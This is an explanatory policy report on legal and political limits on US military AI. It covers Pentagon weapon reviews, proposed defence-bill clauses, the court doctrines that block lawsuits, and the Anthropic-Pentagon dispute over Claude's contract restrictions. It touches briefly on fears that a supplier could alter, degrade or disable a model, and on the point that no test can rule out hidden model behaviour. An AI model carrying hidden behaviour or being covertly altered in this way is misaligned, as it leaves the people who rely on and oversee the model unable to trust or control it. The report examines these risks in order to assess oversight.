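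Commanders also have their own reasons to reject unreliable weapons. A drone that attacks the wrong truck wastes a munition, reveals its position and leaves the launcher free to fire. It might also attack friendly troops. This self-interest probably prevents many bad purchases, but it protects civilians less well. Commanders under attack may still consider a weapon successful if it destroys most launchers and occasionally a family car. Self-interest has not always protected friendly troops either. The Patriot's identification faults, for example, were long neglected. Commanders also need test results to know which weapons to distrust, so cuts to the test office weaken this safeguard too.

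Secrecy about the senior reviews does not show that they are a formality. The officials may have rejected weapons or demanded major changes, and publishing the details could help an enemy defeat the weapons they approved. But the secrecy also prevents the department from showing that the reviews are strict, so outsiders have to take its assurance of rigour on trust.

The department writes, interprets and waives its own rules, and it has cut the staff of several offices that check whether they are followed. It is not known whether the cuts have led it to field a worse weapon, partly because the office that would have recorded the faults is smaller. The public record also does not show whether senior officials have ever refused to approve an autonomous weapon. The department could settle that point by publishing yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers, without naming any weapons. Its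 spokesperson disclosed one such total in 2019, when the number of reviews was zero.

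## Can Congress, the courts or AI companies enforce limits?

A limit on military AI that Defense Department officials cannot rewrite or waive has to come from outside the department. Congress can pass laws and withhold money. Judges can strike down an unlawful order if someone with the right to sue brings a case. AI companies can refuse to sell their software or attach conditions to the sale, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026.

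### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has so far relied mainly on reporting requirements. The table lists the main ones, including two that the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes.

| Duty | Origin | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain it | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, section 251 | Law |
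| Report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Act for fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Law |
| Report waivers under the directive | Act for fiscal 2026 | Law |
| Keep data on failures and near misses | Senate bill for fiscal 2027 | Proposed |
| Report on the accuracy of AI targeting tools | Amendment filed with the House Rules Committee | Proposed |

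Under the 30-day notice requirement, the defense secretary would have to tell the committees about any new text from the revision of the directive that President Trump ordered in June, even if the public never saw it. The requirement does not give the committees a veto over changes. The yearly report covers autonomous weapons, so it probably leaves out Maven and other software that only recommends targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April 2026 Congress had passed no law on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be.

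Individual members can ask for more, but they cannot compel an answer. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions on 12 June and requested replies within two weeks:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by software that recommends targets?
- Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
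- How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation?
- What protects civilians in host countries?
- Has the department briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often?
- Who is responsible for civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for this work?

By Gallego's reasoning, commanders have a military motive for caution. An ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces if an American drone killed civilians there. An enemy that understood this could try to trick a hastily fielded drone into causing such an accident. No reply from Hegseth is on the public record.

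Officials can ignore a senator's letter without breaking the law, but a committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Congress as a whole can also attach conditions to funding. For example, it could forbid spending on a particular drone until the committees had received its test results. Officials who spent the money anyway would be breaking the law.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence authorisation act, finished on 10 June 2026, would go well beyond reporting. The draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, so requiring human judgement by law has some support in both parties.

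| Subject of the clause | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Staff exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for force | No minimum amount of judgement |
| Supervision | Operators can supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control | Hard to meet if a weapon flies beyond radio range |
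| Information | Controllers get adequate monitoring data, and the system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection | Engineers may be unable to explain a model's "logic" |
| Law | Systems operate within international law, rules of engagement and department policy | Largely repeats existing duties |
| Senior review | The department keeps the review process in the 2023 directive | The results could remain secret |
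| Testing | The operational test office ensures that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | The Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds |
| Incidents | The department collects data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Units would have to report their own mistakes |
| Nuclear weapons | No one uses AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Does not cover the choice of nuclear targets |

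The clause on the senior review would change the balance of power most, because a defense secretary could no longer abolish the review by signing a new directive. The clause on records would also be valuable because, if it covered software like Maven, it would require the kind of logs that nobody has published for the war with Iran.

The clause on judgement is weaker because the committee specified the controls and data that an operator must have but did not define "appropriate" any more precisely than the directive does. An officer with a working stop button and full records could still approve a strike in five seconds.

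The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. That version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the bill's stages in the House but no text agreed with the Senate, so all these clauses appear to have still been proposals in early December 2026.

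### Why nuclear weapons are different

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy has no penalty attached, but it remained in force when President Trump rescinded the similar rule in President Biden's 2024 framework, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone.

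The Senate's 2027 clause would turn the policy into a prohibition. Members of both parties had sought one in 2023. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left out her broader ban.

A fixed rule is easier to write for nuclear weapons than for all weapons because it governs only one kind of decision, whether to use them. Only the president can order their use, no president has done so since 1945, and hardly anyone in the armed forces wants software to make that decision. A similar rule for all weapons would apply to thousands of decisions a day, including those of a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile.

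Even the nuclear ban would leave a gap like the one around Maven. Software that wrongly reported an incoming attack could influence the president's decision within minutes, although a human would still give the order.

### Why outsiders can rarely sue

Directive 3000.09 binds only the department's personnel. If the Army fielded a drone without the senior review, the department's leaders could punish those responsible, but a person injured by the drone could not ordinarily sue over the missing review. Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 likewise creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Federal law lets people challenge many government agency decisions in court, but it exempts military authority exercised in the field in time of war.

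A plaintiff also needs *standing*, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In 2017 two journalists, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued because they believed the United States had put them on a list of people to kill. Zaidan pointed to leaked slides about a program that analysed telephone records and had flagged him as a suspected courier for al-Qaeda. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he could not plausibly show that the program had put him on the list. Kareem, an American, said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in Syria. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that he lacked standing too, since he had not plausibly shown that the United States carried out the strikes. People in their position would need the government's records to prove their claims, but they cannot demand those records until a court allows the lawsuit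 to proceed.

The government can also invoke the *state secrets privilege* to withhold evidence that could harm national security, and a judge may dismiss the whole case if it cannot go ahead without that evidence. The Supreme Court established the modern privilege in 1953, when the Air Force refused to give three widows its report on a bomber crash. The report, which became public about half a century later, described maintenance failures, and the families found no military secrets in it. Maven's logs probably do contain secrets, but a judge who defers to the government's description of the logs may never learn which parts are secret.

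Under the *political question doctrine*, judges leave some decisions to the president and Congress. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied it in 2010 to dismiss a case over a missile attack on a Sudanese medicine factory, whose owners denied any link to terrorism. In 2017 it dismissed a case brought by relatives of two men killed by a drone in Yemen on the same grounds. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the second dismissal, but she wrote that congressional oversight "is a joke". If she was right, the courts are leaving these decisions to the president with little oversight from Congress.

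Suing the manufacturer is no easier. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system, claiming that its design was defective. In 1992, a federal appeals court found that the case did not raise a political question, but dismissed it because the law barred claims arising from combat, including those against the companies.

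The families of the children killed in Minab have an obvious injury, and officials have said the missiles were American. If they sued, the families would still face the combat exception, the secrecy of the evidence and judges' reluctance to review a choice of target.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

A company that loses government business can show its injury much more easily. Anthropic's case therefore gave judges a rare chance to examine a dispute about military AI, although they were reviewing a purchasing decision, not a strike.

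The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, which allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But the terms always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans.

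In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic that it had to remove all its restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Hegseth made this a general policy on 9 January 2026, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

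Neither limit prevented the military from using Claude to help choose targets if people approved the strikes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department was also not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would decide on future uses.

Two incidents increased the mistrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply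 Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the questions made him wonder whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier could hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

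### The orders of 27 February

In a social media post, Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

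The United States went to war with Iran the next day, reportedly still using Claude. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing that "we are very close here".

In court the government described the effects more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, Justice Department lawyers said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system under a general licence. These statements greatly reduced the commercial threat to Anthropic, but a contractor who had read only Hegseth's post could reasonably have cut all ties with the company.

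### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | A list that also includes the word "manipulate" |
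| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Next step | Government appeal expected | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the main difference between Anthropic and its competitors.

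Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threats, which treated the same company as both essential and a danger. The two positions are easier to reconcile than she suggested, because a customer can depend on a supplier and also fear that it will withdraw. But that fear could not justify telling a missile manufacturer to stop using Claude for payroll.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of vital technology during a war. The refusal did not affect Lin's order, which covered a separate designation.

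In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. They held that, under the definition, a supplier could "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and that the department could not use old versions forever. They also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

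Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforced the restrictions in its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts agreed more than the results suggest. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower statute. Even if Anthropic cannot alter the current model, it may be able to change the next one. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before use, which should reveal many unwanted refusals, but no test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. That uncertainty applies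 to every company that trains an AI model, so Henderson had good reason to worry about how far the majority's reading could extend.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. CCIA's members have an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but a company negotiating a contract would indeed find it hard to know which conditions it could safely request.

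The court had not decided on the rehearing request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court may be more cautious about a dispute over military supplies. Until a court changes the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

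### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends heavily on the department's policy, which does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI also says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, which would give some protection if the department later loosened its directive.

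OpenAI also described technical safeguards that it would run itself. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won business at Anthropic's expense, so his opinion is weak evidence of how the safeguards work. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether those companies accepted every lawful use without conditions.

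Anthropic's refusal lost it a customer but did not stop the military from finding another model. A company's limit can constrain the department only if the company's product is much better than the alternatives or its competitors insist on similar terms.

### What NSPM-11 says about suppliers

In June 2026 Trump added two rules to NSPM-11 that restrict suppliers. National security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on. They must also ensure that companies cannot disable or degrade such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

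The White House also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year, such as for an urgent operation, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

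Breaking Defense interpreted the rule on contracts as applying to any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, but the wording is less clear. A remote switch would plainly violate the policy, but Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce. An agency could argue that a company that can cancel its contract can "prevent use" of the system. The company could answer that the government had agreed to the condition, and that one disagreement was not a repeated pattern.

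The exceptions are also useful to the government. The National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, a more advanced Anthropic model, when Trump signed the memorandum. The exceptions let him exclude the company in general without losing a product the agency wanted.

### Who should decide on lawful force?

The case for the government starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. In his view, a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but is not entitled to control how the military uses a product the company has sold.

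Company limits may also be hard to apply in combat. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A commander with that little time could not call a supplier or work out whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covered the planned action. If Maven used models from four companies, each with its own limits, its users would need to know which model each function used.

A contract term allowing "any lawful use" limits the Pentagon less than it seems to. No American statute prohibits autonomous weapons as such, and the Pentagon can change the directive that governs them. A supplier that accepts the term is therefore largely trusting the department's future policy. Courts also rarely review whether a particular strike was lawful.

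The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their products. A company that builds a crane to lift ten tonnes can refuse to approve it for twenty, even if lifting twenty tonnes is legal. Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, similarly claimed that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Test results could help settle that claim, but ordering the company to accept all lawful uses would not make the model more reliable.

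This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Amodei's concern about collecting too much data was partly technical, but his view that existing law was inadequate was a political judgement. An AI company has no special authority on such judgements. His supporters can reply that a seller doesn't need special authority to refuse work it considers wrong. The government can reply that the seller should then decline the contract. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

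By then both sides accepted that they could stop doing business with each other. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's strongest argument for doing more is that contractors could bring Claude back into its systems through their own products. That would justify excluding Claude from those products, but not a ban on unrelated business, which punishes the supplier without making any military system safer.

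Even a limit the Pentagon accepts is difficult for a company to enforce. Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude, and Amodei said he did not know whether the software had helped select targets in Iran. A company in this position would probably learn of a violation only from a leak or from the customer. Monitoring every request would improve its chance of enforcing its terms, but would also expose secret operations to the company and give the Pentagon a stronger reason to distrust it.

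Congress could resolve much of the conflict by writing its own limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance into law. A contract for "any lawful use" would then exclude any use Congress had prohibited, whichever company supplied the model.
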